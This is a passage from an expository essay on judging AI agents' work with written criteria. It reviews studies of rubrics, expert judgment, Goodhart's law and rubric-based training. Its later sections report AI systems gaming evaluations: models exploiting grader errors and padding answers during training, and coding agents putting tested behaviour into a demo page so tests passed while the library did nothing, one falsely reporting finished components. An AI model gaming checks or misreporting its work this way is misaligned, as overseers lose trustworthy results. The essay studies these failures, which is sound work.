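The two studies' results probably differ because of what the feedback covered. In the guided version of *RefineBench*, the model received feedback on every unmet item each turn, so if it broke something on the list, the next round of feedback included it. Chen and colleagues' agents received feedback on one item at a time. Anthropic's grader rechecks the whole rubric each round, which should catch damage to anything listed. It doesn't check qualities that the rubric leaves out, so it could miss damage to them. That might be why the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version of a website to a later one with a higher score.

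### Do criteria make review easier?

In Schmalbach's experiment, the contract changed the reports that agents submitted with their work. Three AI reviewers, who didn't know which instructions the agent had received, scored each result. They rated the evidence they received higher under the contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none, and its average score rose from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5. The share of reports that included known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. No agent described the remaining risks under either set of instructions, but agents did so in all four extra runs where a template required it. Under the contract, agents used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for) and took 38% longer.

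Some of this improvement comes from the study's design, because the contract asked for evidence and the reviewers scored that evidence. All of the work was correct, and the reviewers accepted nearly all of it under both sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that fuller evidence helps a reviewer catch bad work. The reviewers and the agents also came from the same family of Claude models, and another Claude model ran the study and drafted the paper.

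Studies with human reviewers are small, and their results are mixed. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced programmers and researchers judged changes that agents had made to software. They made adequate decisions in 18 of 20 cases when given loose extracts from the code, and in all 20 when the same evidence was organised and cross-referenced. The difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

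*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a clearer benefit among people who checked court files against a list of legal requirements. With an AI tool, they were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time on each requirement. But everyone in the study had the list, so the gain came from the tool, and nobody was reviewing an agent's work.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, come closest to the museum director's position. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who reviewed a web-browsing agent's work. One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

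The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the agent's work, including a checklist of requirements, ticked or unticked, with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised 65% of the wrong answers with this summary, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, though the questions differed between the two. In the final study, a new display built around requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster than before, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

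Onagh and Nayebi found nearly the reverse. People who wrote no specification overestimated their program's score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, while those who completed the long template underestimated theirs by 22. The second group's estimates were no more accurate, but a delegator who expects too little will at least check the work again. The studies differ in many ways, including who wrote the list. The programmers had thought about how their program could go wrong, whereas the people reviewing the web agent received a finished list with the boxes already ticked.

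## How much of an expert's judgment do written criteria capture?

The researchers who gave reviewers checklists did not question the lists. But a memo can meet every point on a list and still strike an experienced reader as poor, and then either the reader or the list is wrong. People have argued for decades about which to trust. Some argue that experts know more than they can write down, so criteria fixed in advance miss part of what matters. Others argue that people judge more accurately when they score separate factors and combine the scores by a rule than when they rely on an overall impression.

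### Knowing more than one can list

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and he called the knowledge they can't put into words tacit. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi thought expert skills such as medical diagnosis also depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and example.

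Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, compares two ways of grading university work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and performances. In analytic grading, a marker judges the work on each criterion and combines the results, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the marker judges the whole piece and then gives reasons. Sadler claims that even markers who made no mistakes would give many pieces different grades under the two methods, because a fixed list of criteria often misses a piece's special characteristics.

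Suppose the museum's agent discovers that the family who donated the building made free entry a condition of the gift. A memo that explains this and says little else could be what the trustees need. It would lose marks under the director's four points because it doesn't compare other museums or weigh income against local visitors. A director who read it without the list would probably see its value at once.

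Sadler exempts some technical work, where quality depends only on performance on known measures. A method for solving a class of problems might only need to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases, so a list can cover everything that matters. The exemption would apply to many functional requirements for software, but to very little of the museum memo.

As Sadler points out, nobody has an independent way to check a teacher's judgment of open-ended work. When an overall grade and a grade built from separate criteria disagree, nothing shows which is right. There is some evidence that they do disagree. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared human markers' overall scores for school essays with human scores on separate criteria, such as organisation and word choice. Agreement ranged from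 0.59 to 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But different people gave the two sets of scores, and the criteria didn't fully match the instructions for the overall score, so the difference in method can't account for all of the disagreement.

### Combining scores by rule

The opposing evidence comes mainly from studies of prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Grove and Meehl later summarised 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Mechanical prediction, which uses an equation or another fixed procedure, was almost always at least as accurate as clinical prediction, in which a person weighs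 the information informally, sometimes after talking to colleagues.

Mechanical prediction has a consistent but modest advantage over expert judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that mechanical predictions about health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

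A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a person may not. But it can't use a fact that nobody built into it. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict another visit this week, but anyone who knew the professor had just broken a leg would predict the opposite. The condition on the museum's building is a similar case. Judging by the studies, professionals don't gain enough from spotting such exceptions to make up for their other errors.

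These studies are about how to combine information, which a person can still supply. Grove and Meehl, for example, include interviewers' ratings among the possible inputs. Similarly, a grader may need a lot of tacit knowledge to decide whether a memo treats local visitors fairly, even if a formula then adds that verdict to the others. The research on prediction supports adding up the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the list of criteria covers everything important.

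In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend combining the two methods. Decision-makers choose a few separate assessments in advance, score each one independently, and only then form an overall judgment, which can differ from the average of the scores. Waiting keeps a first impression from influencing the scores. Kahneman used a similar method in the 1950s when he redesigned interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers rated recruits on six traits, then closed their eyes and gave a general rating, which predicted later performance about as well as the sum of the six. Sadler's argument is weaker against this kind of scheme because some of its objections apply only when a formula combines the separate judgments.

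Nearly all of this evidence comes from predictions that can later be checked, such as whether a recruit will do well or a patient will relapse. Researchers can count how often experts and formulas were right, and can use past outcomes to set the formula's weights. The museum's forecast of visitor numbers is such a prediction, so a formula based on other museums' experience might well be more accurate than an expert's impression. But no later event will show whether the memo was good, since a wet summer could make visits collapse even after a careful memo. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, make the same point about legal work, where a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic.

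### A test with 51 lawyers

Yang and colleagues had no outcomes to rank the work by, so they set the order of quality themselves. They took 30 tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, including revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for a first client interview. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do each task at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusual draft.

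The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three pieces of work, one from each level. On some tasks, the lawyer scored the pieces with Harvey's rubric for that task, which legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed. The rubric awarded points for required elements and deducted them for faults such as invented material. On other tasks, the lawyer chose the better piece from each pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

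| | Rubric | Comparative judgment | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.542 | 0.669 | 0.5 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.150 | 0.908 | 0 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes | – |

Lawyers who compared two pieces directly preferred the one from the higher level about two-thirds of the time, while those who used the rubric gave it the higher score only slightly more than half the time. These win rates count a tie as half a win.

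The rank correlation measures something else. For each task, Yang and colleagues first pooled the lawyers' judgments to get one order of the three levels, and then compared it with the intended order. With three levels and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4,

where each d is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. The correct order scores 1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the score to 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives −1. An average of 0.908 is roughly what 25 perfect orders and five with one such swap would produce.

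Pooling the lawyers' judgments makes the gap look much larger. Each pair of levels in a task received between 11 and 23 comparisons. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each prefers the better level 66.9% of the time, the majority prefers it about 93% of the time. If each prefers it 54.2% of the time, the majority does so only about 64% of the time. A gap of 13 percentage points between individual judgments therefore becomes a gap of 29 points between majorities. The correlation also runs from −1 to 1, which makes any gap look twice as large as it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

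The two measures suit different decisions. A company that pays many experts to rank AI models can rely on pooled judgments, so the correlation matters more to it. The win rate matters more to a director who compares two drafts on their own and can expect to pick the weaker one about a third of the time.

Pooling also improves rubric scores less than it improves direct comparisons. If each lawyer tends to choose the better piece, their errors cancel out as more lawyers join. Averaging more rubric scores only gives a more precise estimate of what the rubric measures, which may differ from the intended quality. In the experiment, pooled comparisons ordered neighbouring levels correctly 88% of the time, compared with 57% for average rubric scores.

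### Longer work and better work

The largest doubt about the result is that length may have influenced the lawyers' choices. The piece from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and an excellent piece was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers didn't just pick the longer piece every time, since they would then have scored 0.993.

To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker piece in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent piece, then had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The share of pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

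The researchers split the original preference into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that goes with everything else, and assumed that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Under the model, the win rate would be about 57% if both pieces were equally long, close to the rubric's 54%. That comparison is rough because longer pieces may also have earned more rubric points. Q is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points.

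A preference for longer drafts isn't necessarily a bias. A careful lawyer often writes more because there are more exceptions to cover, and a model that has to write a longer "intermediate" piece may add useful analysis as well as padding. The experiment can't separate the analysis from the padding, but it gives the museum director a reason to set a page limit before comparing drafts.

The intended order of the quality levels assumes that Claude wrote drafts at the levels the researchers requested, which it may not always have done. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 picked the higher of two neighbouring levels in 67–69% of test pairs. But the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real draft may be thorough but badly reasoned. The researchers also tested drafts that mixed strong and weak qualities. GPT-5.4's comparisons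 still outperformed its rubric scores by about the same margin, though no lawyer judged those drafts.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

The experiment tested only one set of rubrics, and better ones might have done better. Most of the criteria didn't pick up the difference between levels of work. When lawyers scored two pieces from different levels on the same positive criterion, they gave both the same points about three-quarters of the time. Between excellent and intermediate work, the excellent piece earned more points on 14.1% of criterion comparisons and fewer on 10.5%.

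Five of the rubrics suggest one reason. Of their 84 items, 67 matched one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, and most of those matched completeness. With such a rubric, a grader can check whether a memo mentions a deadline, but not whether its advice about the deadline is good. Experts may have left out the other qualities because they couldn't put them into words, as Polanyi would expect, or because completeness is easier to write criteria for, and the scores don't show which.

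Comparisons had the smallest advantage over rubrics among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, with win rates of 0.557 for comparisons and 0.506 for rubrics. For lawyers with four to seven years' experience, the rates were 0.743 and 0.555. This doesn't fit very well with the explanation that comparisons work by drawing on tacit knowledge, because the most experienced lawyers should then gain most from them. However, the senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have disagreed with the researchers about what good work looks like; a partner might reasonably prefer the shorter memo, for example.

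Another explanation is that people, whatever their expertise, find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one alone. Eight AI graders also had higher win rates with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8's win rate was 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics, though a grader that favoured longer work would also have scored well on these pairs.

Using the rubric, GPT-5.4 awarded excellent work more points on average than intermediate work (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so excellent work had a slightly lower net score. A longer piece contains more sentences for a grader to fault, so absence-based criteria may penalise thoroughness unless the deductions take length into account. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 scored excellent work above intermediate work from 37% to 83%, but made little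 difference to how often the lawyers did so.

Comparative judgment shows which of two memos is better, but both could be unacceptable. This limitation matters more to a delegator than to someone ranking AI models. The director could compare a new memo with one that the trustees accepted last year, so that winning the comparison would be something like a pass mark. Losing would still give the agent little information, whereas a rubric can at least identify what the memo missed. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide the comparison instead of to produce the score.

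### Exam answers with and without a key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) appears to reach a more favourable conclusion about written criteria. Six low-cost AI configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in the marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders or from other noise. A reliability of 1 means that the choice of grader makes no difference to an answer's mark.

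For twelve of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the marking guidance and had the graders mark the same answers again.

| What the graders received with the question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect, but removing the official answer as well cut reliability sharply and raised the average mark by 7.4% of full marks. How much this harmed the grading depended on whether graders could work out the answer themselves. They could still tell the six writers apart on a mathematics question, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers fell to about a third of its earlier size.

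In Lin's paper, the "rubric" includes the official answer, and nearly all of the rubric's effect came from that answer. The criteria were probably redundant because they mostly awarded points for parts of an answer that the grader could already see. Lin never deliberately tested the criteria without an answer, so the result doesn't show that criteria are useless in general. The museum director has no official answer to supply, and people delegating judgment-heavy work usually don't either.

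Three of the twelve questions come close to it by accident. For these essay questions, the exam board published no official answer, only criteria defining between 22 and 26 levels of performance. The graders' scores for the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, with or without those criteria. Because Lin used no human markers, the study doesn't show whether the essays were about equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

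A delegator can sometimes supply part of an answer key. The director can look up last year's visitor count and the museum's running costs before the memo arrives, and give both to the grader. Lin's results suggest that these figures would help a grader more than another sentence about accuracy in the criteria, though the figures wouldn't help with judging the recommendation.

### Criteria that graders apply differently

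Even when a list contains the right criteria, graders may disagree on whether work meets them. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check research reports from three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria that AI researchers had written. The two graders disagreed on 21.5% of the verdicts. Among the larger categories of criteria, they disagreed most often on those that called for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations (27.9% of verdicts). They disagreed on about 15% of verdicts for criteria that asked for a list of items.

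These categories are crude because the researchers sorted criteria by keywords. Criteria with words suggesting depth had one of the lowest disagreement rates, at 14.3%, although depth seems like a matter of judgment. Criteria with words suggesting quantities had the highest rate, at 36.7%, but based on only 30 verdicts. The graders also agreed least about the system that both ranked first. This is a concern for people who delegate, because they rarely need a careful grader to identify obviously bad work.

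In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini accepted what Claude rejected. A delegator who switched from Claude to Gemini as the grader would therefore see scores rise even though the work was the same. Nobody had established the right verdicts, so the results don't show whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

A test on chemistry exams compared an AI grader's marks with human ones. They agreed on 31 of 32 answers when the criterion was a specific fact about the charge on an atom's core, but on only 5 of 32 when the criterion was that the student "partially explains" a relationship. The rubric had a separate criterion for a full explanation, and the grader checked each criterion on its own. It may have counted full explanations as partial ones too, while the human markers treated the two as alternatives. If so, adding "but not fully" to the criterion might have fixed much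 of the problem.

Padding was also hard for a grader to catch. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations with known labels, and Gemini 3 Flash identified only 14% of the replies labelled too long, compared with 70% of those labelled too short. It matched the label for factual accuracy 87% of the time, but only 38–58% of the time on scales such as helpfulness, which have several levels. More options leave more room for error, and most of its choices were within one level of the label. The museum's director might therefore get more consistent verdicts by asking whether the memo gives a reason against its recommendation than by asking for a fairness score out of five.

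### The pull towards what is easy to check

Professional criteria writers know which criteria cause disputes and have reason to avoid them. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent that tests research agents on 203 practical questions from work and everyday life. Experts spent over 4,500 hours building it and wrote 4,014 criteria. Their guidelines prioritized objective criteria and allowed matters of preference only when unavoidable, and only for optional aspects of the answer. Writers were also told to avoid vague adjectives and to include any fact a grader would need. About 40% of the criteria name a particular number, event or document.

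These rules are sensible but don't remove all disagreement. When experts checked reports against 402 of the criteria, they initially disagreed on 65, or 16%. The rules also affect what the score measures. If the museum's director followed them, the ban on invented figures would be a core criterion, and weighing income and local visitors "with equal care" might become optional, though the trustees may care more about that than about the ban.

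A score built from checkable points can still track quality fairly well. In a separate exercise, people ranked seven AI systems by their reports on 30 tasks, and ranking the systems by rubric score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is the best evidence here for detailed lists, but the design of the exercise made agreement more likely. People judged the reports on factual accuracy, completeness and formatting, which the rubrics also covered, so the comparison couldn't reveal a quality that the rubrics left out. It also compared rankings of whole systems rather than individual reports, and averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise.

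The lawyers had a harder job because they had to distinguish between versions of the same task done by a single model. A list of facts may be enough to tell a strong research agent from a weak one but not to tell two competent memos apart.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Much of the evidence for rubrics is about whether graders agree, which researchers call reliability. They distinguish it from validity, which is whether a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that depends on who gave it can't track the work closely. But graders can also agree on a score that isn't valid. Two graders will agree on whether a memo fits on two pages, but that doesn't make length a good measure of the memo's advice.

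When Wang and colleagues tested possible graders, one version of Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of the criteria but matched the experts' verdicts only about 76% of the time, so it was repeating its mistakes. Lin found a related pattern on six exam questions with little or no marking guidance. Graders were unusually consistent when they re-marked the same answer to these questions, largely because they gave almost every answer a similar mark.

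Experts' overall judgments, by contrast, may reflect the right qualities but vary from one reader to the next, so a single expert's verdict is a noisy measure. METR found that maintainers turned down nearly a third of changes that their own projects had accepted. In the legal experiment, a lawyer's preference between two levels matched the majority preference of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers had usually read different versions.

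Weights can also make a score less valid without affecting agreement. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. They had an AI model play five experts and pick out the essential criteria. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the heavier weights tended to go to criteria the model had rated less essential. Real experts might have agreed with the original weights, so this is evidence of disagreement about the weights more than proof that they were wrong.

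Another of their figures, which depends less on who is right about the details, is that work could on average miss one essential criterion, meet all the others and still keep as much as 95% of the score. This happens because long lists give each criterion little weight. In a list of 20 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 5%, however important it is, unless the director makes it a gate.

Without later outcomes, a delegator can test validity only by comparing the list with some other judgment. Yang and colleagues propose that researchers use new rubrics to score the legal work the team released, and see which rubrics agree best with the lawyers' choices. The museum could try this on a small scale by scoring two old memos, one the trustees found useful and one they didn't. If the second memo scores higher, the list may be missing something the trustees noticed. But the trustees may have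 liked the first memo because it was longer or told them what they wanted to hear.

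## What happens when an AI system works to satisfy the written criteria?

Scoring two old memos can show whether the museum's list roughly matches what the trustees value, but nobody wrote those memos to satisfy the list. An agent that has read the four points, or that gets a grader's verdict on each draft, writes to satisfy them, so a high score is weaker evidence of a good memo than it was for the old ones.

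### Why a target stops being a good measure

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For instance, a counterargument in the museum's memo is a stronger sign of care if nobody asked for one.

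*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows formally that if an AI system's written objective leaves out something that matters, continued optimisation can sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the score. But that result describes very strong optimisation, far stronger than an agent applies when it revises a memo three times.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how the same thing can happen without trickery. In one example, teachers are paid by their students' test scores, and critics fear they will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, the critics can be right even if the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to the money. A fixed wage can then produce better teaching than any bonus.

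A small example shows why. An agent has ten hours for the memo and spends m of them checking figures, which the director can measure, and the other 10 − m on the argument, which the director can't. The memo is worth m × (10 − m), since good figures are useless without an argument and the reverse. Left alone, the agent would spend two hours on figures. The director offers a reward of b for each hour's worth of checked figures, and the agent finds it increasingly costly to depart from its habit, so it maximises

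bm − (m − 2)².

The solution is m = 2 + b/2.

| Reward (b) | Hours on figures | Hours on argument | Worth of the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first increase in the reward improves the memo because the agent had been neglecting the figures. Doubling the reward from 6 to 12 cancels that whole improvement, even though the figures keep getting better. If the agent had already been spending five hours on the figures, any reward would have made the memo worse. A weaker incentive therefore produces better work once the measured quality is already getting enough effort.

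The example assumes that every hour the agent spends on figures leaves one less for the argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other, in which case a stronger reward for the measured task makes more sense. For example, an agent that goes through the visitor records may find its best argument in them.

An AI agent earns no wage, but it does work within constraints, such as the two-page limit. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to the rewards that designers give AI systems. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The director could have one agent compile the figures under strict criteria and a second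 write the argument under looser ones.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also models effort moving from unevaluated qualities to evaluated ones. More worryingly, it conjectures that a capable enough agent would start to produce work that is harder to evaluate. Adding criteria might then stop helping, because the agent could make the evaluation worse faster than the delegator could improve it.

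### Students who write to the criteria

Schools have shared their assessment criteria for much longer than AI companies have. In *Assessment as learning?*, Torrance (2007) studied academic and vocational courses in schools and colleges, training at work, and adult education. Clear criteria had encouraged a lot of coaching, practice and feedback intended to raise achievement. But Torrance concluded that they had also encouraged an instrumental attitude, and that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning.

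This is narrowing, since students can meet every criterion honestly and still learn less than their teachers hoped. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of gaming, in which a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a state test.) The parallel with delegation is only partial. A school wants the student to learn, and the essay is mostly evidence of that. The museum's director wants the memo itself and doesn't care what the agent learned about museums, so the director loses only what the memo lacks because the criteria left it out.

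### A model trained against a rubric

Training pushes a model toward satisfying the criteria far more strongly than a single job does. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, used rubric scores as the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

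The reward was the same weighted average that the museum's director would use. The general formula also gives credit for avoiding undesirable things, but every criterion in the training data described something desirable. The model never saw the rubrics and learned about them only through its scores.

A rising score can mean that the answers are improving, that the grader is making mistakes in the model's favour, or that the rubric is missing something. To find the grader's mistakes, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel had no influence on the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate:

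exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

Suppose the grader newly credits four criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the whole panel rejects one with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 2. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%, so half of the model's apparent improvement is probably grader error. The measure is cautious because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

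The researchers compared two graders. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker one, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. With the weaker grader, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, much as the timber firms exploited the Forest Service's, and the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

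Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed that quality had suffered. Under the weaker grader, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the grader's own scores kept rising. Under the stronger grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer did not state or support, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. The museum's first point is prone to the most common mistake because it requires both a recommendation and the strongest reason against it. The director would do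 better to split the point in two.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found similar mistakes by taking 1,000 training answers that had earned credit for a criterion and having another model remove everything that met it, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. For example, one criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and a grader accepted an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. A delegator can easily copy this test by cutting the counterargument out of a memo and checking whether the grader still gives credit for it.

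### When the grader is right and the rubric is not

The researchers at Scale AI then looked for gaps in the rubrics. They took the medical model trained with the stronger grader and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

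| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The second comparison still used some criteria. The judges scored the first five qualities in the table before giving an overall score. They were instructed to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the training produced. A more neutral instruction might have given a figure below 78.4%, but it would be less likely to reverse the result, given how far conciseness and accuracy fell.

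The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, not what it avoids. When an AI classifier sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence-based weight that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, presumably because one stock sentence suits almost any medical question. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

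The model may have made more false claims mainly because it wrote longer answers containing more claims overall. When the researchers followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of criteria met (−0.01).

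All this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not retrain the model with a better-balanced rubric to see whether its answers improved, and they ran each training set-up only once. The models were also small. The main one has 7 billion parameters, and the researchers used versions with 14 and 32 billion only to confirm that grader errors grew.

They found the same pattern on HealthBench's questions, but it was weaker, and overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41. They link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. That explanation is doubtful, because the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality didn't use them. The questions themselves may have been less prone to the problem.

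### One agent revising one piece of work

In training, a trick that raises scores is rewarded again on thousands of other questions and becomes part of the model. An agent revising a memo gets only a handful of verdicts, and the model behind it doesn't change, so the pressure on the criteria is much weaker. But the agent can often read the criteria and the grader's reasons, so it doesn't need thousands of attempts to work out what earns credit.

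The evidence on this second case is thinner. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had one AI model revise essays while another judged them. The judge and human readers scored the original essays similarly, but after several rounds the judge's scores were well above the human ones. The gap was larger when the writer and the judge shared the same conversation history, which is a good reason to give a grader its own context, as Anthropic does. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, so it may well be weaker still with current models, though they may also have found subtler ways to get high scores from a judge.

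Rao and Callison-Burch had a model rewrite an agent's standing instructions to address the criteria that its work kept failing, an approach between training a model and revising a single piece of work. The agent's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, roughly matching instructions written by experts, but unsupported factual claims remained common. They also warn that the new instructions are closely fitted to that rubric and that model.

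Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report the most detailed recent experiment in *Building to the Test*. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, meaning code that other programmers can reuse. The agent had a working original to copy, and the researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve it could run them as often as it liked, but saw only each test's name and whether the test passed.

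Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries and scored between 148 and 189. With them, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222; in the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of those eleven runs, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page that tests like these need to display the table. The matching part of the library was missing or did nothing. In one of these runs, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another, the agent reported a finished set of table components but had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

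The instructions for every run called for reusable parts. Half of the runs with tests also included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The Claude agent built working libraries in all three of its runs with that warning and in one of three without it. The GPT agent bypassed its library in all five runs in which it used the tests. Even the four working Claude libraries lacked the packaging file and the agent's own tests, both of which it had included when it was given no tests.

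Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a proper library would have passed them all. Eighteen runs of one task can't show how common the behaviour is. At the museum, the most likely equivalent is a memo with a neat sheet tracing every figure to the accounts, but a recommendation that doesn't use those figures.

### Showing the criteria or keeping some back

Despite these results, there is good evidence that showing agents the criteria helps. The agents that couldn't see the tests didn't deliver what the researchers wanted either. In the Scale AI study, the untrained medical model met 25% of the rubric by weight when it saw only the question, and 75% when it also saw the rubric. Training that rewarded the model for meeting the rubric without seeing it never brought its score close to 75%.

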